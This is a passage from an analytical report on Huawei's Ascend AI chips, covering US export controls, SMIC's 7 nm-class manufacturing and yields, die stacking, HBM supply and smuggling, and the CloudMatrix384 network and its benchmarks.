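The second rule also restricts sales of AI chips to foreign data centers. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a measure on remote access to American computing power, without mentioning foundries, and a BIS page gives 19 November as the publication date. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the part about foundries. The rule narrows the ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, and the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

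TSMC immediately stopped filling the affected customers' orders at 16 nm and below unless they obtain a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report says TSMC had been able to check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs to see whether they were restricted, but can no longer rely on that check for these customers. It will generally offer them only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The US government's list of approved designers contains no mainland Chinese companies.

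Under this rule, Sophgo could not have ordered a 7 nm die without a licence, however harmless the specifications looked. TSMC is also checking the owners, packaging companies and shipping routes behind orders from overseas subsidiaries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026) reports that the US wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

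Huawei probably loses little, because it has been unable to order openly from TSMC since 2020. Its Chinese competitors lose more. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. If those companies turn to SMIC, Huawei will have to compete with them for factory capacity.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm-class dies

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one exposure. The smallest spacing between repeated lines that a machine can print in one exposure is about λ / (2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength of its light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light its lens can gather.

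SMIC's best lithography machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35, so they cannot print lines less than about 71 nanometres apart in a single pass. An extreme ultraviolet machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, has a limit of about 20 nanometres. The densest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a spacing of roughly 40 nanometres. SMIC can print it in two passes, each printing every other line, because each pass then needs a spacing of only 80 nanometres. Two passes would not be enough for a spacing of 30 nanometres, because each pass would need a spacing of 60.

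TSMC also started 7 nm production with deep ultraviolet light alone, so the method is known to work. It made the original 910 on N7+, a later version of the process that added extreme ultraviolet light for some layers. TSMC then moved to denser processes, while SMIC has had to extend the older method further than other foundries needed to.

SMIC has improved its process in steps it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3P. A 400-square-millimetre die could hold up to 45 billion transistors at SMIC and 90 billion at TSMC. To match the transistor count of an 800-square-millimetre TSMC die, SMIC would need almost 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the largest single die the printing equipment can expose.

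Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise density only slightly, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei will probably use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028. TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by then, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's through 2030.

### Why smaller dies suit SMIC

SMIC's current yields are not public. CSIS reported about 20% for SMIC's 7 nm process in early 2025, but TrendForce's summary does not give the die size. Epoch AI offers a more useful illustration because it relates yield to die size. It assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres.

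If 70% of 1.37-square-centimetre dies work, the earlier yield formula, e^(−D×A), gives a defect density D of about 0.26 per square centimetre. The same density then gives estimated yields for the die sizes used in the 910C and the 950. About 80 of the larger dies and 143 of the smaller ones fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| | 665 mm², as in the 910C | 400 mm², as in the 950 |
|---|---|---|
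| Share of dies that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die packages per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 |

In this illustration, SMIC gets more than three times as many packages from a wafer with the smaller dies. Each package has less silicon, but each wafer still yields twice the area of working silicon.

Actual yields could be considerably higher, because Huawei can use some defective dies. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a 400-square-millimetre die has one defect on average. About 35% of the dies have none and another 37% have exactly one. If that defect is in a core unit, Huawei can switch the unit off and sell the package as a slower grade. At best, the 72% of dies with no more than one defect would be usable, although a defect in a shared part, such as a memory connection, could still ruin a die.

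SMIC's output also depends on its 7 nm capacity, which CSIS put at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 comes to about 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips, which would require about 2.9 million working dies if packaging yield is 75%. With the yields in the table, SMIC would need about 4,700 wafers a month to make them. If each die were 665 square millimetres, SMIC would need about 16,800 wafers a month, leaving little capacity for Huawei's phone chips or for other customers.

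These figures combine an assumed yield with an old capacity estimate, so they can't show how many wafers SMIC uses. But they are consistent with Epoch AI's view that memory, rather than logic, limits Huawei's production in 2026.

### Does SMIC make the 950?

Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950's dies with its N+3 process, but cites no teardown of the chip. The evidence for this is therefore strong but less direct than the evidence that TSMC made the 910C's dies.

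Huawei can't have used its stock of TSMC dies for the 950, because those were finished 910B dies. The 950 has smaller dies with new circuits for FP8 and FP4, and nobody can add circuits to a finished die. Some foundry must therefore have made new dies after the Sophgo route closed. SMIC had a suitable process, N+3. TechInsights found it in the Kirin 9030 Pro phone chip after taking apart a Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max, according to its *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*.

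Huawei could still have used another intermediary to order the 950's dies from TSMC. CSIS warned in 2025 that companies on the approved list might be tempted to place orders for Huawei, and that Huawei could try the same approach with Samsung or Intel. But making hundreds of thousands of 950s would require a large order, at a time when TSMC was examining Chinese customers much more closely. A laboratory could settle the question by comparing the 950's bit cells and wiring with those of the Kirin chip.

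### SMIC's foreign tools

SMIC makes its dies in China, but largely with foreign machines. Its most advanced lithography machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and it has bought other equipment from the United States and Japan.

Applied Materials made 56 unlawful shipments of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, worth about $126 million in total, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The shipments needed licences because SMIC was already on the US Entity List. The $252 million penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum.

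Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC dies as it makes 910Cs, but SMIC can keep printing wafers on a foreign lithography machine for many years after deliveries stop, as long as it can maintain the machine and find spare parts. Export controls on equipment therefore limit SMIC's growth more than its current production. They also hold back its yield, because they cover some of the tools that a factory uses to make its process more reliable.

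### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's low transistor density is to stack dies. Its LogicFolding technique divides a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, which fits more transistors into a given area of the package without making them smaller.

The difficult part is connecting the layers. Memory makers join the layers of high-bandwidth memory with solder bumps, but these are too large and too far apart for a circuit whose two halves constantly exchange signals. LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly and allows far more connections in the same area. Some signals can then travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die on a long wire. This can raise the clock speed and save power, partly because long wires need extra circuits called buffers to keep signals from slowing down.

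Huawei says its partly folded Kirin phone chip of 2026 fits 54% more transistors into the same area, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. It plans to use the technique in several generations of phone chips before bringing it to AI chips with the Ascend 990 in 2030.

Huawei says the Kirin line went from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, a 54% increase that puts it above the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. Huawei must be counting differently from Epoch AI, which gives only 113 million for N+3, the process used for the 2025 flagship phone chip. The same 54% increase from 113 million would give about 174 million, well below N3P.

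Stacking also makes the yield problem worse if the manufacturer bonds dies before it knows which ones work. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, both dies would be good in 49% of stacks made from the small Kirin dies. The share would fall to about 12% for 400-square-millimetre dies and less than 2% for 800-square-millimetre dies, even if the bonding never failed.

A manufacturer can avoid most of that loss with die-to-wafer bonding, in which it tests the dies and bonds only the good ones. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins two whole wafers before they are cut, so a good die can end up on top of a bad one. Huawei's choice of method may determine whether it can fold a large Ascend die at a reasonable cost.

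Heat is another reason to begin with phones. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. In a stack, heat from one layer has to pass through or around the other. Larger dies also make power delivery, alignment and warping harder to manage.

China is in a better position for bonding than for lithography. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory, which runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects. Most bonding machines come from European suppliers such as Besi and EV Group, and export controls do not cover the machines. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, but Besi sells to many companies, so the increase can't be attributed to Huawei. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

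The controls would matter more if Huawei needed a third layer. Huawei aims for 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. By its way of counting, two layers of its 2025 technology could hold at most 310 million, so it will need either a denser process or more layers. A middle layer needs vertical connections through the silicon, and export controls already restrict the equipment for filling those connections with metal and some of the equipment for etching them.

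## The memory: Samsung and SK Hynix stacks and their Chinese replacements

In 2025, TechInsights found TSMC logic dies and older high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's 910C. The memory was HBM2E, according to an excerpt that a forum user reposted from Bloomberg's article on the teardown (*华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*). One sample contained Samsung's memory and another contained SK Hynix's.

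The 910C's specifications fit this finding. Its eight stacks hold 128 GB and supply 3.2 TB/s, or 16 GB and 0.4 TB/s per stack, which is typical of HBM2E.

According to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules.

These replies don't contradict the teardown, which can show who made a stack but not who sold it to Huawei. Until December 2024, memory makers could sell HBM to many other Chinese companies, which could then pass it on. TrendForce reported that the think tank CSIS suspected Huawei had bought much of its memory from Samsung before the deadline, possibly through shell companies.

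### Why memory limits production

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches deep holes through wafers of DRAM and fills them with copper. It grinds the wafers down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies and stacks eight or twelve of these fragile dies on a base die, which routes signals in and out. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* attributes a stack's performance to the DRAM dies, the base die and the packaging that joins the layers. It predicts that each will hold back CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, at a different generation of HBM.

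Losses compound with each layer. If a manufacturer adds each layer successfully 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work. At 95% per layer, only 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work.

HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts an HBM3 die at three or four times the size of an ordinary DRAM die. An eight-layer stack therefore uses as much silicon as 24 to 32 ordinary dies, before any losses.

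*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) argued that HBM had become the bottleneck for Ascend chips. Huawei had a stock of TSMC logic dies and could get more of them from SMIC, but no Chinese company could make HBM in large quantities. The Decoder's summary of the analysis, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, reports that SMIC is no longer the main constraint.

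### How much of the stockpile was left

Epoch AI has estimated how many 910Cs Huawei could still make in 2026 from HBM that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls. The calculation goes as follows:

- **Huawei's share:** Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each. If 80% went to Huawei, it had 10.4 million.
- **Used in 910Bs:** Huawei made about 300,000 of these chips in late 2024 and 2025. If 80% of packages worked, it had to assemble 375,000. At four stacks each, they used 1.5 million stacks.
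- **Used in 910Cs:** Huawei made about 610,000, which means assembling 762,500 packages. At eight stacks each, they used 6.1 million.
- **Left over:** 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 = 2.8 million stacks. They would fill 350,000 more 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

The number of stacks per chip is well established, but the 80% share and the 80% packaging yield are assumptions, and the production figures are Epoch AI's own estimates. CSIS's industry sources put the packaging yield at about 75%. The size of the stockpile is also uncertain. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of about 11.4 million stacks, all from Samsung, but the SK Hynix memory in the teardown shows that Samsung was not Huawei's only source.

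The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes to the inputs can change it a lot. Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input changed | Stacks left for 2026 | 910Cs they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei received 90% of the stacks | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
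| Chinese companies bought 11.4 million stacks | 1.5 million | 152,000 |
| 75% of packages worked | 2.3 million | 215,000 |

If Huawei had received less than about 58% of the 13 million stacks, it would have run out before 2026. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the stockpile was nearly gone than of how many chips remained. CSIS's sources also described a limited supply, saying in early 2025 that Huawei estimated it had enough HBM for about a year's production.

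The calculation also shows that memory was scarcer than logic dies. If the higher count of TSMC dies is right, Huawei entered 2026 with enough of them for about 400,000 more 910Cs, but enough stockpiled memory for only 280,000. SMIC could make more logic dies, but Huawei had no known Chinese source of HBM2E.

### Is foreign memory still reaching Huawei?

Epoch AI assumes that some of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, leaving enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips. It therefore raises its estimate of 910C production in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

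The evidence for that amount is weak. Analysts noticed sharp rises in the monthly revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's products. Epoch AI treats the revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at $15 each and assigns 80% to Huawei. But higher prices or more legitimate customers can also raise a distributor's revenue. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, which a processor designed for HBM2E normally can't use, because the newer generations organize their data lines differently. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

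*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by The Information that offers more direct evidence, though from anonymous sources. According to the report, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This would pass both the cost and the legal risk to the customers.

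The report also describes how smugglers exploit a gap in the US rules. The rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but restrict finished packages according to the power of their processors. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data center and has packaging companies outside mainland China attach HBM to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where technicians remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

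Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The smuggling route doesn't require either company to sell to Huawei. But TechRadar, quoted by Stan, pointed out that The Information's report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. The report is reasonable evidence that smuggling happens, but it provides almost no evidence of how much memory gets through.

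Smuggled memory now seems too expensive to be a good basis for mass production. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now costs about $4,000. Epoch AI assumes $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack, which fits the older price but not the new one. The 950DT needs four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at the broker's price, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip.

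### What Huawei means by "proprietary" memory

For the 950 series, Huawei replaced standard HBM with two kinds of memory under its own names, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. In his 2025 roadmap speech, Xu called them "proprietary HBMs" and presented HiBL as a low-cost type and HiZQ as the faster one.

"Proprietary" means that Huawei owns the design, not that it manufactures the memory. Huawei could have designed the base die and bought the DRAM dies, or it could have specified the whole stack and paid another company to make it. In either case, the DRAM could be foreign. Xu named no manufacturer, and according to TrendForce, Huawei has not disclosed where or how either type is made. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes the 950s as the first Ascends with memory that Huawei designed itself, and also notes that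 the company has revealed little about production.

The 950DT gets 4 TB/s from four HiZQ stacks, or 1 TB/s from each, as much as Blackwell gets from a stack of HBM3E. A standard HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 0.82 TB/s. To reach 1 TB/s, HiZQ must either run its lines about as fast as HBM3E does or have more of them.

Huawei is certainly working on memory with more data lines. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice the data-pin density of the two South Korean makers' current products. Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026) reports that the design has 4,096 data lines, compared with 2,048 in HBM4, and that Huawei will describe it at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027.

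A wide interface would suit a company that can't buy the fastest DRAM. With 4,096 lines, each line needs to carry only about 2 gigabits per second to supply 1 TB/s, compared with almost 8 with 1,024 lines. It is not known whether HiZQ 2.0 already uses a wide interface.

The new design would be hard to manufacture cheaply. Its five layers are joined by wafer-to-wafer bonding, so the manufacturer can't leave out bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59% of the stacks would have five good layers. A conference paper also doesn't show when such memory could be produced in volume, or at which factory.

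### Does the 950PR use phone memory?

The 950PR's memory, HiBL, probably isn't HBM in the usual sense, although Xu called it that. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops. One reason is that Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of these chips.

A picture that supposedly shows the 950PR also supports this explanation. Two compute dies sit in the middle, with what look like large memory modules above and below them. Epoch AI thinks these modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which needs very short connections. However, the picture may not be genuine, and CXMT could have made a custom memory that is neither standard LPDDR nor standard HBM.

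The specifications also support this. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses a lower grade of the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, seven eighths of the full chip's 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. This suggests that the full chip has eight equal blocks of memory, each with 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s, and that the card uses seven. A 16 GB stack of older HBM2E in a 910C has twice the bandwidth of one of these blocks.

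LPDDR could supply the necessary 1.6 TB/s. LPDDR5X, a recent version, can carry about 8.5 gigabits per second on each data line, so it would need about 1,500 lines. The 910C's eight HBM2E stacks have 8,192 lines, each less than half as fast. Fewer lines are easier to route over a longer distance, which would explain why the modules in the picture can sit farther away.

With this memory, the 950PR has the same capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. At Huawei's announced FP8 speed of 1 PFLOPS, the 950PR has to perform 625 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, two and a half times as many as the 950DT. Prefill easily reaches that ratio, but decode for a single user doesn't.

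Huawei may avoid HBM again in the planned 960PR. Its 192 GB and 2.4 TB/s give it the same ratio of bandwidth to capacity as the 950PR, and are exactly what twelve such blocks would provide. Epoch AI saw no sign of further non-HBM chips in Huawei's plans through 2029, but that was before Huawei split the 960 into two versions.

### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of revenue, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earned nearly all HBM revenue.

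CXMT has found it much easier to make samples than to start mass production. Zuhair reported in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that it had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and aimed to launch the product in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* found that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making the next generation, HBM3E, in small quantities.

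In the most detailed account, dated 28 October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met its specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, including a revised version meant to improve the yield.

At a yield of 25%, against SK Hynix's 70%, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks to get the same number of good ones. If all the losses occurred while adding layers, these yields would mean that each layer of an eight-layer stack goes on successfully about 84% of the time at CXMT and 96% at SK Hynix. A fairly small improvement at each step could therefore greatly raise CXMT's output.

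In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, one of the people told Reuters, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung, meanwhile, was already selling HBM4.

Other Chinese suppliers are smaller or less certain. XMC, a foundry under the flash-memory maker YMTC, bought equipment to make about 3,000 HBM wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

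Huawei may also be trying to get its own memory factory. *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* describes reports of a DRAM plant in Shenzhen that Huawei is building with the memory maker SwaySure and the city government, with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. Nobody has independently confirmed the plan. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* links the reports to an alleged network of 11 factories behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies having.

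### Where does the 950DT's memory come from?

Customers had working Huawei 950DTs by the end of November 2026, so someone had made the fast memory the chips need. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and that smuggled stacks could be enough for another 80,000.

The figure for Chinese memory now looks high. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip, so if CXMT began limited production of HBM3E in November or December, most of that memory would reach Huawei's chips in 2027. CXMT could have been making HBM3 earlier, but standard HBM3 is too slow for the 950DT. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) concluded in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei's memory had no named source.

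Several things could explain this. Huawei may have shipped far fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected. CXMT may have made custom memory for Huawei with a wider interface, which the reports on its standard products didn't cover, or a larger share of the memory may be foreign. The 950DT can't use the old stockpile, because four stacks of HBM2E would give it only 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s.

Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB and the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that this version has four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones. It assumes that every 950DT shipped in 2026 is this version, because CXMT is more likely to manage eight layers than twelve. With the 70 GB model from the earlier example, a 96 GB chip has room for 13 conversations of 2 GB each, compared with 37 on a 144 GB chip.

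Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times. This is consistent with a continuing shortage, wherever the memory comes from.

### Three kinds of dependence

Whether a chip "relies on" foreign memory depends on when the memory was made and what a supplier could still cut off. Three cases need separate names:

- **A foreign part from stock:** a foreign company made the part, and the buyer already has it. New export controls can't take it away, but production ends when the stock runs out.
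- **A foreign part still in supply:** a foreign company still makes the part, and new units reach the buyer legally or through smugglers. Better enforcement could stop production quickly.
- **A domestic part made with foreign tools:** a Chinese factory makes the part on imported machines, often with imported materials. Controls can slow the factory's growth and make repairs harder, but it can keep producing for years.

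CXMT's products belong to the last group. In their study of Huawei's 384-chip machine, Patel and colleagues noted that CXMT and SMIC had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools but still depended on some foreign chemicals and materials that only one supplier makes. Cutting off those supplies would hurt CXMT much sooner than a ban on new machines, because a factory uses up chemicals every day.

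Making HBM requires more export-controlled tools than making LPDDR. HBM has copper connections through the silicon, which LPDDR lacks, and US controls cover much of the equipment for making those connections. Grinding machines, which come mainly from Japan, face few restrictions, according to Epoch AI.

The table applies these definitions to the memory in Huawei's three latest chips.

| Chip | Likely memory | Kind of dependence | Evidence |
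|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Samsung and SK Hynix HBM2E | Foreign part from stock; perhaps some still in supply | Strong for the makers, from a teardown; speculative for continued supply |
| 950PR | LPDDR or something similar, probably from CXMT | Domestic part made with foreign tools | Moderate: timing, specifications and a picture, but no teardown |
| 950DT | HiZQ 2.0, maker unknown | Domestic part made with foreign tools, foreign part still in supply, or some of each | Weak |

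The New York Times wrote in February 2026 that Huawei's chips contained Samsung parts. That is true of at least some 910Cs, and at least some contain SK Hynix parts. Many 910Bs probably contain Samsung parts too, since Epoch AI assumes that their memory came from the same stockpile.

There is no good evidence that the statement was true of the 950PR, which Huawei was just starting to sell. The 950DT had not been released, and only a teardown could show whether the statement applies to it now. If The Information's sources are right, the statement will apply to many 960DTs in 2027, this time because of memory that Samsung and SK Hynix are still making.

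## Whether more chips can make up for weaker ones

Huawei mainly compensates for its weaker chips by using more of them. This requires a network that lets hundreds or thousands of chips share one job, and enough chips to build many such systems. Huawei has been much more successful with the network than with the supply of chips.

### How CloudMatrix384 joins 384 chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many. The chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, and a slow network leaves their arithmetic units idle. Data centers therefore have a very fast network inside each group of chips and a slower one between groups. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 chips in a group, while Huawei's CloudMatrix384, introduced in 2025, has 384 Ascend 910Cs.

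*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The machine fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four general-purpose processors, and the other four hold only switches. Every server has seven switch chips, each linked to 16 different switch chips in the switch racks. That makes 7 × 16 = 112 central switch chips. Each has 48 ports, one per server, so data can travel between any two servers through one central switch chip.

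The links leaving each server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once. Engineers call this a non-blocking network. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that the longer route adds less than a microsecond of delay.

Each 910C can send about 0.4 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s for a Blackwell chip sending data within its rack. But according to Epoch AI, the Blackwell chip's bandwidth drops to 0.1 TB/s when data leaves the rack. Nvidia therefore has the better network for a job that fits on 72 chips, while Huawei may have the better one for a job that needs 300.

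### What Huawei measured

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and SiliconFlow, tested 256 of the machine's 384 chips with DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many separate sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The team ran it in INT8 because the 910C doesn't support FP8.

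Ninety-six chips processed prompts and 160 generated answers. Those 160 chips contain 320 dies, and each die held one expert per expert layer. Each of these layers had 256 different experts, 32 duplicates to share the load, and 32 copies of an expert that every token uses.

The next table compares their results with published results for Nvidia's H100, running a serving program called SGLang, and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

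| | 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ordinary result | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prompts, ideal or near-ideal load | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850–2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's output at both stages, far above the popular estimate of 60%. It has about 76% of the H100's eight-bit speed, so it produced more tokens per unit of peak speed, but each chip was still slower. The paper claims only this greater efficiency, though some press reports said that Huawei's machine ran R1 faster than H100s did.

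Huawei's headline figure for prompts, 6,688, is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly. In practice, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the busiest chips delay the rest. For the answer figure, the software guesses one extra token at each step, and the team assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right. The H100 result relies on the same kind of assumption.

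A chip's total output also falls steeply when users want faster answers. The 1,943 tokens per second came from each chip handling 96 conversations at once, at about 20 tokens per second each. When the team required about 67 tokens per second for each user, a chip could handle only eight conversations, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, by Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025), describes the commercial service Huawei runs on these machines. The team reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per 910C, again at about 20 tokens per second for each user. The service normally aims for about 29 tokens per second for each user, so its everyday output per chip is probably lower. In one setup, the team spread a DeepSeek model over all 768 dies in the machine, using 288 for the experts and 480 for attention, the part of the model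 that relates each token to earlier ones.

These papers are good evidence that the network works at this size, but weaker evidence of the performance a customer would get, because Huawei's engineers tuned the software themselves and chose a model that suits the machine.

### Comparison with Nvidia's rack

SemiAnalysis compared CloudMatrix384 with a rack of 72 GB200s, the rack version of Nvidia's B200. The figures below are from the table Tom's Hardware published.

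| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is ahead in speed and memory because it has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's machine, and it takes up 16 racks instead of one. Five of Nvidia's racks would have slightly fewer chips than CloudMatrix384 (360) but deliver three times as many PFLOPS (900).

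Huawei's 1.7-fold lead in speed also depends on the number format. In FP4, a four-bit format, the GB200 rack reaches about 720 quadrillion operations per second. The 910C's fastest format is INT8, in which the whole Huawei machine reaches about 580 quadrillion. For models that run well in four bits, the single Nvidia rack therefore has the higher peak speed.

To match the 180 PFLOPS of Nvidia's rack, Huawei would need 60% of its machine, which would draw about 335 kW, 190 kW more than Nvidia's rack. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $130,000 a year. That is small compared with the price of the hardware, since 72 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each cost $2.9 million.

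Electricity is also easier to get in China, which has several times the generating capacity of the United States, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP considers comparisons between single machines misleading, because customers can connect as many Nvidia servers as they like. It thinks performance per dollar and the number of chips a company can make matter more.

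### Why the 8,192-chip machine is different

Huawei designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor to CloudMatrix384, for up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. The 1,024-chip machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 is therefore one eighth the size of the full design.

At this size, Huawei can't keep the network non-blocking. CloudMatrix384 stops at 48 servers because each central switch chip has 48 ports. A larger machine needs more layers of switches, and to avoid congestion, each layer must be able to carry everything that all the chips might send at once. The extra switches and optical parts take up space, use power and break down. Huawei instead gives neighboring chips strong connections and has distant ones share connections.

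The advertised bandwidth isn't enough to work out how much this reduces performance. Huawei gives 2 TB/s per chip, or 1 TB/s in each direction, but this is only the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network. If every chip in one half of the machine sent data to the other half at full speed, the links between the halves would have to carry 4,096 TB/s. If they could carry only a quarter of that, each chip could send only 0.25 TB/s.

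Engineers call the capacity of those middle links the bisection bandwidth. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither this figure nor the bandwidth between particular pairs of chips. Huawei has published totals, such as 34,000 TB/s for the 15,488-chip version of the Atlas 960 that it originally planned. But that total is 2.2 TB/s per chip multiplied by the number of chips, so it would be the same however congested the middle links became.

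Jobs are affected least when their heaviest traffic stays between nearby chips. An operator could run 128 separate copies of a model, each on 64 chips, and send very little data between racks, but smaller machines could do that just as well. Jobs in which every chip exchanges large amounts of data with every other chip would be affected most.

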